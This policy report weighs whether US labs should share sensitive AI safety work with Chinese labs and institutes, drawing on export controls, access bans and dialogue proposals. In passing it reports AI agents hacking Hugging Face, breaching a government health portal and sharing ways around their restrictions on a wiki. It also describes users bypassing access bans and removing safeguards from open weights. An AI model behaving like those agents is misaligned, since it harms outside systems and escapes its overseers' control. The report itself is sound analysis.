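# Trust in Chinese AI labs and the sharing of sensitive AI work across national lines

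## What can be shared, and between whom

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and researchers in both countries study how such models could do harm. Some of this work is sensitive because it reveals a dangerous ability in a model, tests for one, or creates one as a by-product. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether to share sensitive work across national lines, especially between these two countries. Much of the disagreement is about how far outsiders can trust Chinese companies and institutes.

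### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, was one in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it led the publicly available models with 65 points on an index that combines many tests, while the highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

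Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Most American frontier developers keep their weights private and let customers send in requests and receive answers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, also describes intermediate arrangements, in which developers let customers connect their own software to a model, or even adjust it by further training (fine-tuning), without giving them the weights.

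Nobody can undo an open-weight release. A hosting site can take the model down, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The safeguards are also unreliable. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but a user who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. In 2025, several of the companies concerned released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

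Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation of cyberattack skill might have the model attack a series of protected computer systems and record how many it breaks into. Allied countries already work together on evaluations. The American and British AI safety institutes, both government bodies, tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats this exercise as an exemplary case of collaboration.

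### What can cross a border

"Sharing AI work" can mean agreeing on a glossary or building a model together, and a person can reasonably favour one and oppose the other. The table below lists items from least to most sensitive. The order is a rough judgement, made for this report, of how much harm a hostile or careless recipient could do with each item.

| What is shared | Example | What a recipient could do with it |
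|---|---|---|
| Risk vocabulary | A common definition of an "AI incident" | Compare its own rules and records with those of others; its models gain nothing |
| Incident notices | A warning that an AI system has escaped its test environment and attacked outside computers | Check its own systems and tell an accident from an attack; learn that the sender has a weakness |
| Testing procedures | Instructions and software for running an evaluation | Run the same test and compare scores; use the score as a target when training its own models |
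| Test results | A named model's scores on cyberattack tasks | See how far the sender has come and where its models are weak |
| Safety techniques | A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably | Make its own models safer, and perhaps more useful and powerful too |
| Security practices | The measures by which a lab guards its weights | Guard its own weights better, or look for gaps in the sender's defences |
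| Details of dangerous capabilities | The exact requests and steps that led a model to produce a working attack | Repeat the attack, or train its own model towards it |
| Weights | A full copy of a trained model | Run the model, remove its safeguards, train it further and pass it on |
| Joint development | Shared staff, code, data and computing power | Learn how to build the next model as well as run this one; plant hidden flaws in the common work |

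How sensitive something is to share depends about as much on the level of detail as on the kind of thing shared, so the categories are less uniform than a table makes them look. This is clearest for security practices. Two rivals could write a common standard for protecting weights, as Bucknall and colleagues propose, while each keeps its actual defences secret, but a map of one lab's network would be much more sensitive. Evaluations also vary. A test of skill at cyberattack may well expose national secrets, while a test of whether a model gives biased answers does not.

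Sharing testing procedures can also reveal ways to improve a model. Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to draw out its best performance. One such method, telling the model to think step by step, raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their products. Bucknall and colleagues therefore regard such methods as particularly sensitive.

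Their own assessment uses four risks instead of a ladder. Joint safety work might advance the most capable models everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or let a hostile partner plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw for later use. They judge codified protocols and verification (ways for one party to check another's claims without relying on its word) easier for rivals to share. They judge shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but do not advise against trying. They assess only the risks and leave the benefits of each area to later research, so their assessment alone cannot determine what is worth sharing.

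A lab can share anything in the table with a chosen partner under conditions, or publish it to every lab in every country at once. A safety technique in an open paper is available in Beijing the day it appears, whether or not anyone trusts the labs there. Trust in a particular partner therefore matters mainly for work that its owners would otherwise keep to themselves.

### The possible partners

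Companies hold most of the items in the lower half of the table, since they train the frontier models. University groups work mostly on techniques and tests, which they already share fairly freely across the border. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. State-backed institutes run evaluations and write standards. Only governments can bind their companies by law or set up an official line for incident notices, like the one the United States proposed to China in September 2026.

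Seven Chinese organisations come up repeatedly in the debate:

- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, makes low-priced open-weight models. In one week of October 2026 it received 24.5% of developers' requests on OpenRouter, a platform offering models from many companies, and so led all providers there, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).
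- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen family of models.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including the Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned above.
- Z.AI, which also goes by the name Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Its shares have traded publicly since January 2026.
- MiniMax went public in the same month and earns most of its revenue outside China, as Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* notes.
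- StepFun is a start-up in Shanghai that trains its own general-purpose models.
- The Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institute. With Concordia AI, an independent Chinese organisation working on AI safety, it wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier models that sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse the same six companies that are on this list of illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They make the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China calls it groundless.

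A Bank of America analyst quoted in Mint counts more than ten Chinese AI labs, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the number of strong Chinese developers in the dozens. A university spin-off, a retail giant and a state-backed institute have different owners and different reasons to behave well, so there is probably no single answer to whether Chinese labs can be trusted.

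### Three kinds of trust

The word "trust" in this debate covers at least three separate judgements, and a partner can pass one and fail another.

Trust in a partner's intentions is the belief that it will use what it receives for the agreed purpose. That trust is misplaced if, for instance, a lab helps design a verification tool in order to build a loophole into it.

A well-meaning partner may still lack competence at safety and security. It may misread a test, lose model weights to thieves, or let a model get out of control. This worry applies to American partners as well as Chinese ones. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A Chinese institute deciding whether to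 send sensitive material to an American company would have reason to ask about that incident.

The remaining judgement is whether a lab is independent enough of its government to keep a promise the government wants broken. Chinese labs attract the most suspicion on this point. Beijing claims a say over what its labs send abroad. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and, until the new rules take effect, required companies to register exports of those technologies in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed such registrations a week later, according to state media reports summarised in Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026).

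The proposal would still leave a good deal of room for exchange. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promises near-immediate clearance for open release, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. The United States has its own export controls, which American academics may have to consult before they work with foreign colleagues. A rule about technology leaving China is also little help with an American lab's main concern, whether Chinese officials could obtain what the lab sends there.

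Different items require different kinds of trust. An incident notice requires very little. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted by Lim and Kok, says the American proposal for an alert system requires no prior strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. Test results are useful only if the partner tested competently and reported honestly. A private transfer of weights requires all three kinds of trust, and they must last, because the recipient keeps the copy even if its management or government changes.

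### Three positions

People who would keep sensitive work at home or among allies argue that democracies need a large lead over China in AI, and that sharing such work with a Chinese lab shrinks that lead. Advocates of selective sharing argue that some safety work can be shared across the border even when there is little trust, because it reduces the danger for everyone while giving a rival little help. Advocates of open or joint development argue that wide access lets more people inspect and improve models and defend against misuse, and that it spreads the power of AI beyond a few firms and countries.

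Of the items in the table, the first group would share little below the incident notices with a Chinese lab, the second would also share some of the safety techniques and security standards, and the third would go as far as sharing weights or running joint projects. Real people don't fit these groups as neatly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the same essay also calls for cooperation with China on the pace of AI development. Some supporters of openness are similarly cautious. Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from Concordia AI and Z.AI, sets out the benefits of open weights at length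 but adds that these benefits do not decide whether a developer should release any particular frontier model.

The positions differ on four questions, most of them factual. How have Chinese labs behaved so far in testing their models, disclosing what they find and keeping their commitments? How much does safety research also advance capabilities, given that a method for making a model more obedient may also make it more useful? How well do closed labs keep their secrets? If their methods reach competitors within months through departing staff, published papers or distillation, refusing to share gives up some safety and does little to hold back the rival. And does restriction prevent a country from developing a capability, or only delay the work or move it elsewhere? Someone may accept losing a good deal of cooperation if they expect restriction to delay a capability by several years, but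 probably not if they expect a delay of a few weeks.

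## The case for keeping sensitive work at home or among allies

The case for keeping sensitive AI work away from Chinese labs does not depend on Chinese researchers being dishonest. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A country whose models are well ahead can afford to spend time making them safe, and it keeps the most dangerous capabilities out of a rival state's hands.
2. Sensitive work that reaches Chinese labs shrinks the lead.
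3. A Chinese lab cannot refuse its government, so the state can have whatever the lab receives.
4. Nobody can take the work back afterwards.

If all four claims hold, sharing sensitive work with a Chinese lab risks a permanent loss, whatever the people at the lab intend.

### What a lead is for

This position has shaped American policy for years. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise, partly because officials worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the underlying belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

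Dario Amodei combines this concern with a call to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His two reasons for slowing are that AI systems have begun helping to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he limits any slowdown to the length of the American lead. If American companies slow by more than that, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. On this reasoning, a country with a two-month lead can spend at most two months on extra testing, rather than the twelve that a twelve-month lead would allow.

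Amodei says a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if those projects escaped the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* and finds the argument more asserted than demonstrated. He objects that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, which a better model does not supply by itself. His objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where a capable model is most of what an attacker needs. He grants that a Chinese system would be a serious strategic advantage if American defenders could not detect or counter its attacks.

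Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the paper argues, the Chinese state would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argued similarly on 20 November 2026 that American labs need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he praised a new agreement with China on human involvement in major military operations, and said it had nothing to do with the competition.

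A narrow lead may also make the leader less careful. Anthropic expects that if American and Chinese labs are nearly even, companies will feel more pressure to skip safety measures before a release, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It hopes for an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which could give democracies time to set rules.

### Why sharing would cost the lead

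Chinese labs already gain a good deal from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about six or seven months behind American labs, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on American models' outputs, read about promising techniques, and buy training materials cheaply once the leaders have paid full price. If the estimate is roughly right, this following has already cut the United States' potential lead in half, and deliberate sharing would shrink it further. The estimate is crude, though, and because it covers everything that Chinese labs pick up from American ones, it doesn't show how much a particular test or safety technique would add.

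Amodei would block as much of this as he can. In January 2026, he wrote about chips that he saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry in the critical years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In his September essay, he also backs stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

The claim about state power implies that a lab's good character offers little assurance that sensitive work is safe with it. Anthropic says in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that the law can compel firms under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these firms struggle to resist wherever they operate.

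Sensitive work can't be taken back once it is shared, so people who are unsure about a partner have a reason to wait. If Americans withhold something they could safely have shared, they can still share it next year. But waiting can also do permanent harm, because a lab that is never warned about an accident may repeat it.

Relations between the United States and China narrow the options further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. According to the broadcaster VOA, he said China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also applauds the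 new incident channel and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### Who may use the models

American labs apply the argument even to their ordinary products. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies in other countries, such as a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary. The ban covers any company in which owners from an unsupported region hold more than 50%, directly or indirectly, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in the article, called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to hold back, so its general position suits its business, but an Anthropic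 executive put the revenue lost to this rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that Ant Group and ByteDance got around the ban by using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* mentions VPNs, which disguise a user's location, as another workaround. Anthropic responded by increasing detection and closing more accounts.

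OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules again in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI began screening outside services that give users direct access to its models. Anthropic's updated policy considers both where users are and who owns their company. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). If the passports triggered the closures, the checks probably shut out some harmless people, while a well-funded company can look for another intermediary.

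### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public both at home and abroad. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that a month later only Anthropic's researchers, a handful of trusted partners and some vetted security researchers had access. The stated reason was that most of the software flaws the model had found were either unrepaired or still within the period in which finders keep quiet to allow repairs. An open release could have helped attackers find the same flaws first.

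Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, who were among those with access, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is the company's own account and covers bugs fixed, not attacks prevented, but it suggests that defenders can make good use of a head start.

The model caused alarm in China. One cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to an automatic Gatling gun that the other side had mounted while China was "still sharpening our swords". In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats and claimed they were already being used as weapons, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

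Geopolitechs also describes a suspicion among Chinese observers that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is overwhelming. These observers would expect a larger American lead to bring less cooperation, whereas Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Neither side offers much evidence, though the answer matters a good deal to whether the position can deliver the safety cooperation its supporters say they want.

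Withholding a model also makes it more attractive to thieves. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US government commission on relations with China that China has to steal Mythos to learn what it can do, because the model is not available to try. The labs' backlog of thousands of newly found flaws makes the labs an even more tempting target. Keeping work at home therefore protects it only if the labs can keep intruders out.

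Withholding powerful American models is more effective if China withholds equally powerful ones. Otherwise, as Geopolitechs points out, terrorists and criminals could get them from Chinese developers. People who want to share nothing sensitive with Chinese labs therefore have their own reason to negotiate with Beijing about controls.

### Sharing among allies

A lab or institute that will not share sensitive work with China may still share it with Britain or Japan. Amodei proposes that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Government safety institutes already cooperate among allies, and the British and American institutes tested o1 together. In 2024 the United States hosted a meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco and did not invite China. Official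 talks between the United States and China in Geneva had gone badly a few months earlier. According to Geopolitechs, some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models.

An ally is less likely to use what it learns against the sender, and a leak would often harm both. Even so, allies have reason to hold back their most revealing tests, such as those that measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, because each new recipient is another place thieves could steal them from.

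A government may also restrict allies along with rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday, after a private letter from the US Commerce Department. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, McGuire says that the letter restricted access from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. If so, it applied to a British engineer in California as well as a Chinese engineer in Hangzhou. Some details of the letter are still private, and the restriction did not keep the Fable models off the market permanently, but an ally that plans its defences around an American model can lose access to it at short notice.

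Beijing objects to the whole arrangement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in response to Amodei's essay that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

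### Defenders left without the tool

Many countries besides China are outside the circle of partners, and attackers can exploit their computers too. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that many developing countries are among the most exposed, because their infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A botnet can include poorly protected machines anywhere, so attackers may use a neglected hospital server in a country outside the circle to help attack a bank in a partner country.

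Supporters of limited release can reasonably argue that it also helps people without access to the model when they use the same software. When the Firefox developers use the model to repair their browser, users in Kenya and China can install the repair without anyone sending the model abroad. Giving the model to thousands of organisations would make it much easier for attackers to obtain.

This answer does not help with software that only one hospital or power company uses, or with machines whose owners never install updates. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency asked the operators of critical infrastructure to reassess their defences against AI-driven threats, but the operators still have to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic could admit more trusted defenders abroad without changing anything for Chinese labs, and that would probably answer much of the objection. Chinese hospitals would still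 be left out, though perhaps not for long. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China is expected to have a model as good as Mythos within months.

### Whether anyone spends the lead

A lead allows time for safety only if the leader slows down at some point. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". On that view, a lab can hardly spare a month for extra tests. Qian notes that one way to widen the gap is to let AI speed up AI research, but this is one of the two dangers that led Amodei to call for slowing down.

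The race could also provoke the conflict that a lead is supposed to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might act against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, before the United States gained a lasting advantage. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to others and set off an arms race.

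Liu Shengyu, a Chinese researcher at DeepSeek, fears an American lead in AI for much the same reason that Amodei fears a Chinese one. He wrote in September 2026 that he had no choice but to join the arms race, since other companies would develop their models anyway. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* also quotes him as saying, however unfairly, that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

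The best reply to the racing objection is that slowing down may shrink the lead less than people assume. Suppose Chinese labs gain about six months by following American ones. If American labs then hold each finished model for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap hardly changes. ChinaTalk estimates that stricter measures, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research, would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The United States could then protect its lead through secrecy and worry less about speed.

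This reply depends on the same crude estimate of what Chinese labs gain by following. Delaying a release also doesn't slow what a lab builds and runs internally, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

The reply also doesn't show that the United States would use the extra time for safety work. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Under Trump's approach, a longer lead would still keep some capabilities from China for longer, but it would give little extra time for safety work.

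## The case for sharing selected safety work with China

Most people who favour selective sharing accept that the United States and China will keep competing in AI, and several want American export controls to stay. But they argue that both countries have an interest in making each other's models safer, because an AI accident in one country can do damage in the other, and criminals can misuse one country's models to harm the other. They add that some of the knowledge that makes models safer can be shared with little downside.

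### Harm that crosses the border

The clearest recent accidents happened at an American company. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board, where they posted roughly 18,000 times and shared ways to get around their restrictions. Khalid (2026) points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that no Chinese model, lab or engineer was involved in this or in the later attack on Hugging Face. VOA reports that Australia has since said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If agents can reach systems in Germany and Australia, agents from an American or Chinese lab could presumably reach a hospital in the other country.

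Help can also come from China. Xiao Qian, deputy head of a Tsinghua University research centre on security and strategy, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an open-weight model from Z.AI reportedly helped contain the Hugging Face attack.

Sharing safety work could also help protect Americans from misuse of Chinese models. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. A pathogen made with its help could spread beyond China, so Americans would gain if Moonshot AI learned to train firmer refusals. Because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, users can undo such training, so firmer refusals would stop a casual user but probably not a determined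 group with some technical skill.

Even an accident that does little damage could be dangerous if a government mistakes it for an attack. Before the May 2026 summit, Xiao warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. A government with little time to decide and little trust in the other side might retaliate for something nobody ordered. A larger American lead would not remove this danger, so even people who oppose sharing other sensitive work have a reason to support exchanging incident notices.

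Sharing safety technology with a rival has a precedent. During the Cold War the United States shared permissive action links, a technology for keeping control over nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have hit Americans. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, credits this success partly to earlier contact between experts on both sides. The lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Unlike permissive action links, which do not make warheads more powerful, methods for making an AI model safer often make it more useful as well. Supporters of selective sharing disagree mainly about how to handle this problem.

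### How much to share

In January 2025, RAND argued for building contacts without sharing technology. It gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly and can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. It also pointed out that a test of a model's skill at cyberattack could help a lab train that skill.

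RAND's other worry is that a safety technique may encourage riskier use, even if it adds no power. American officials declined to share the nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had firmer control over them. The Chinese army might likewise put a somewhat more controllable model into weapons sooner, while the model was still unreliable.

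RAND therefore preferred subjects such as risk-management procedures, incident reporting, and red lines for models' abilities and behaviour. Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. China had no official national safety institute when RAND wrote, so RAND suggested working with Chinese institutions that already did similar work. Chinese experts have since formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to fill this role (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

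Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would extend sharing further into technical matters. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he expects each government to make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". The two sides would share limited information about new threats and good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. He particularly wants them to share approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its operator's control. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

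The percentages are only an illustration, and nobody has a common scale for measuring both quantities. The rule also overlooks the possibility that a technique could pass Sheehan's test and still lead a general to rely on a model too early. But the general might have used the model anyway, in which case the technique makes everyone safer. The choice between RAND's version and Sheehan's depends a good deal on which of these happens more often, and neither RAND nor Sheehan offers evidence on this.

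Sheehan thinks that after some hours of discussion, Americans can usually tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk and worked on the safeguards, so they don't have to take Chinese officials' word for it. This seems right, but such discussions provide evidence of competence, and a competent partner can still misuse what it learns.

Liu Chong heads the centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the South Korean news agency Newspim, he proposed shortly after the September 2026 summit that the two countries start by agreeing on how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as security incidents, and when developers should slow or stop training. He prefers a system that adjusts the response as risks change, rather than fixed red lines, because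 the technology moves too quickly for anyone to draw a clear limit.

An agreed vocabulary could help prevent mistaken suspicion. Suppose an agent copies itself to an outside server during a test and someone deletes the copy an hour later. If American officials count this as an incident and Chinese officials do not, the Americans could mistake China's silence for concealment.

Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about risks, because so many of their best models are closed. This would apply mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI and their American competitors. He wants mature safety tools to become public goods that any country can use, which could include techniques that RAND would keep in the United States, depending on what counts as mature.

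### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

Exchanges of this kind work only if both sides worry about some of the same things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents that they collected in April 2024. They included laws, government standards, draft laws by scholars, company white papers and technical reports on new models, but left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

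Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or form of regulation it concerned, using a scheme adapted from one at Georgetown University. They labelled 430 passages in all. For each subject, two of them separately graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not calculate how often the labellers agreed, so the grades rest largely on informed judgement.

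They found strong overlap on only two risks, unreliable performance and too little information for users about how systems work. Overlap was moderate on bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. On regulation, both countries favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, scholars and officials together. They agreed moderately on evaluations and outside audits, and only weakly on liability and what developers should have to disclose.

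The grade for dangerous capabilities covers some large differences:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Both sides raised these, though Americans did so more. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, mentioned the danger in a 2024 draft and dropped it from a later one. CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals but filed the subject under illegal content, near gambling and pornography. The Biden administration asked how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can already find on the internet.
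- **Persuasion.** American labs worried about models that can change people's minds on a large scale, while Chinese authors wrote little about it. Chinese rules do cover algorithms that can mobilise the public, so Beijing could come to share the concern.
- **Autonomy.** Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more in the United States.
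- **Security of systems.** Both sides wanted to prevent the theft of weights. Chinese companies and standards bodies paid more attention to flaws in the surrounding software and computing platforms, a subject that came up in only two of the American documents.

These results slightly weaken the shared-accident argument, because the two countries agreed most about ordinary product safety and much less about runaway agents. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore suggest that technical standards bodies handle reliability, while talks between governments cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the spread of models to terrorists and criminals. They also caution that the areas where the countries agree are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

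The comparison is also out of date. Government agencies wrote 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. China has narrowed the gap on autonomy, at least on paper. CAICT's November 2025 report lists "alignment resistance" and AI self-awareness among the frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. TC260's newest framework names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of tests, though it is non-binding guidance, according to a Chinese technology analyst in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

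People who have negotiated with China expect less from such overlap than safety researchers do. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible subjects for government talks. The former officials gave only two subjects more than a 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, chemical, biological and nuclear threats and the danger from non-state groups scored highest. Thirteen people, drawn largely from his own contacts, are too few to support firm conclusions, but the former officials had seen more such talks fail.

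### Spying, bargaining and prestige

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor's *Debatable* that an AI dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Former American officials answer that Washington would also learn about China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Both sides can be right, because whoever knows more about a subject gives more away by discussing it in detail. The United States probably knows more about technical safety, while China knows more about running a national system for registering and testing models. American negotiators can therefore limit what they give away by choosing which subjects to discuss. The former officials' answer is weakest for the detailed tests that Sheehan most wants to discuss.

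Sceptics also expect Beijing to use safety as a bargaining chip. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese delegates came to the 2024 Geneva talks hoping to get export controls lifted. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments, and that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Kimmel, who favours talks, concedes that a government content with the status quo can gain just by prolonging them.

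Sheehan would refuse to bargain. He argues that safety measures won't work if China adopts them only as a reluctant concession, because the problem keeps changing and demands real effort. He would walk away from Chinese officials who only wanted chips. After visiting China in the spring of 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) likewise argued in *Ahead of Beijing* that cooperating against a shared danger is not a concession. China's record on treaties also matters less if the exchange doesn't involve a treaty. But without commitments, a Chinese lab could listen and do nothing.

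Safety is hard to keep separate from trade. Xiao recommends that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is a sensible way to keep both sides talking, but it would also let Beijing delay an American export control by scheduling a meeting, which is the sort of concession the sceptics fear.

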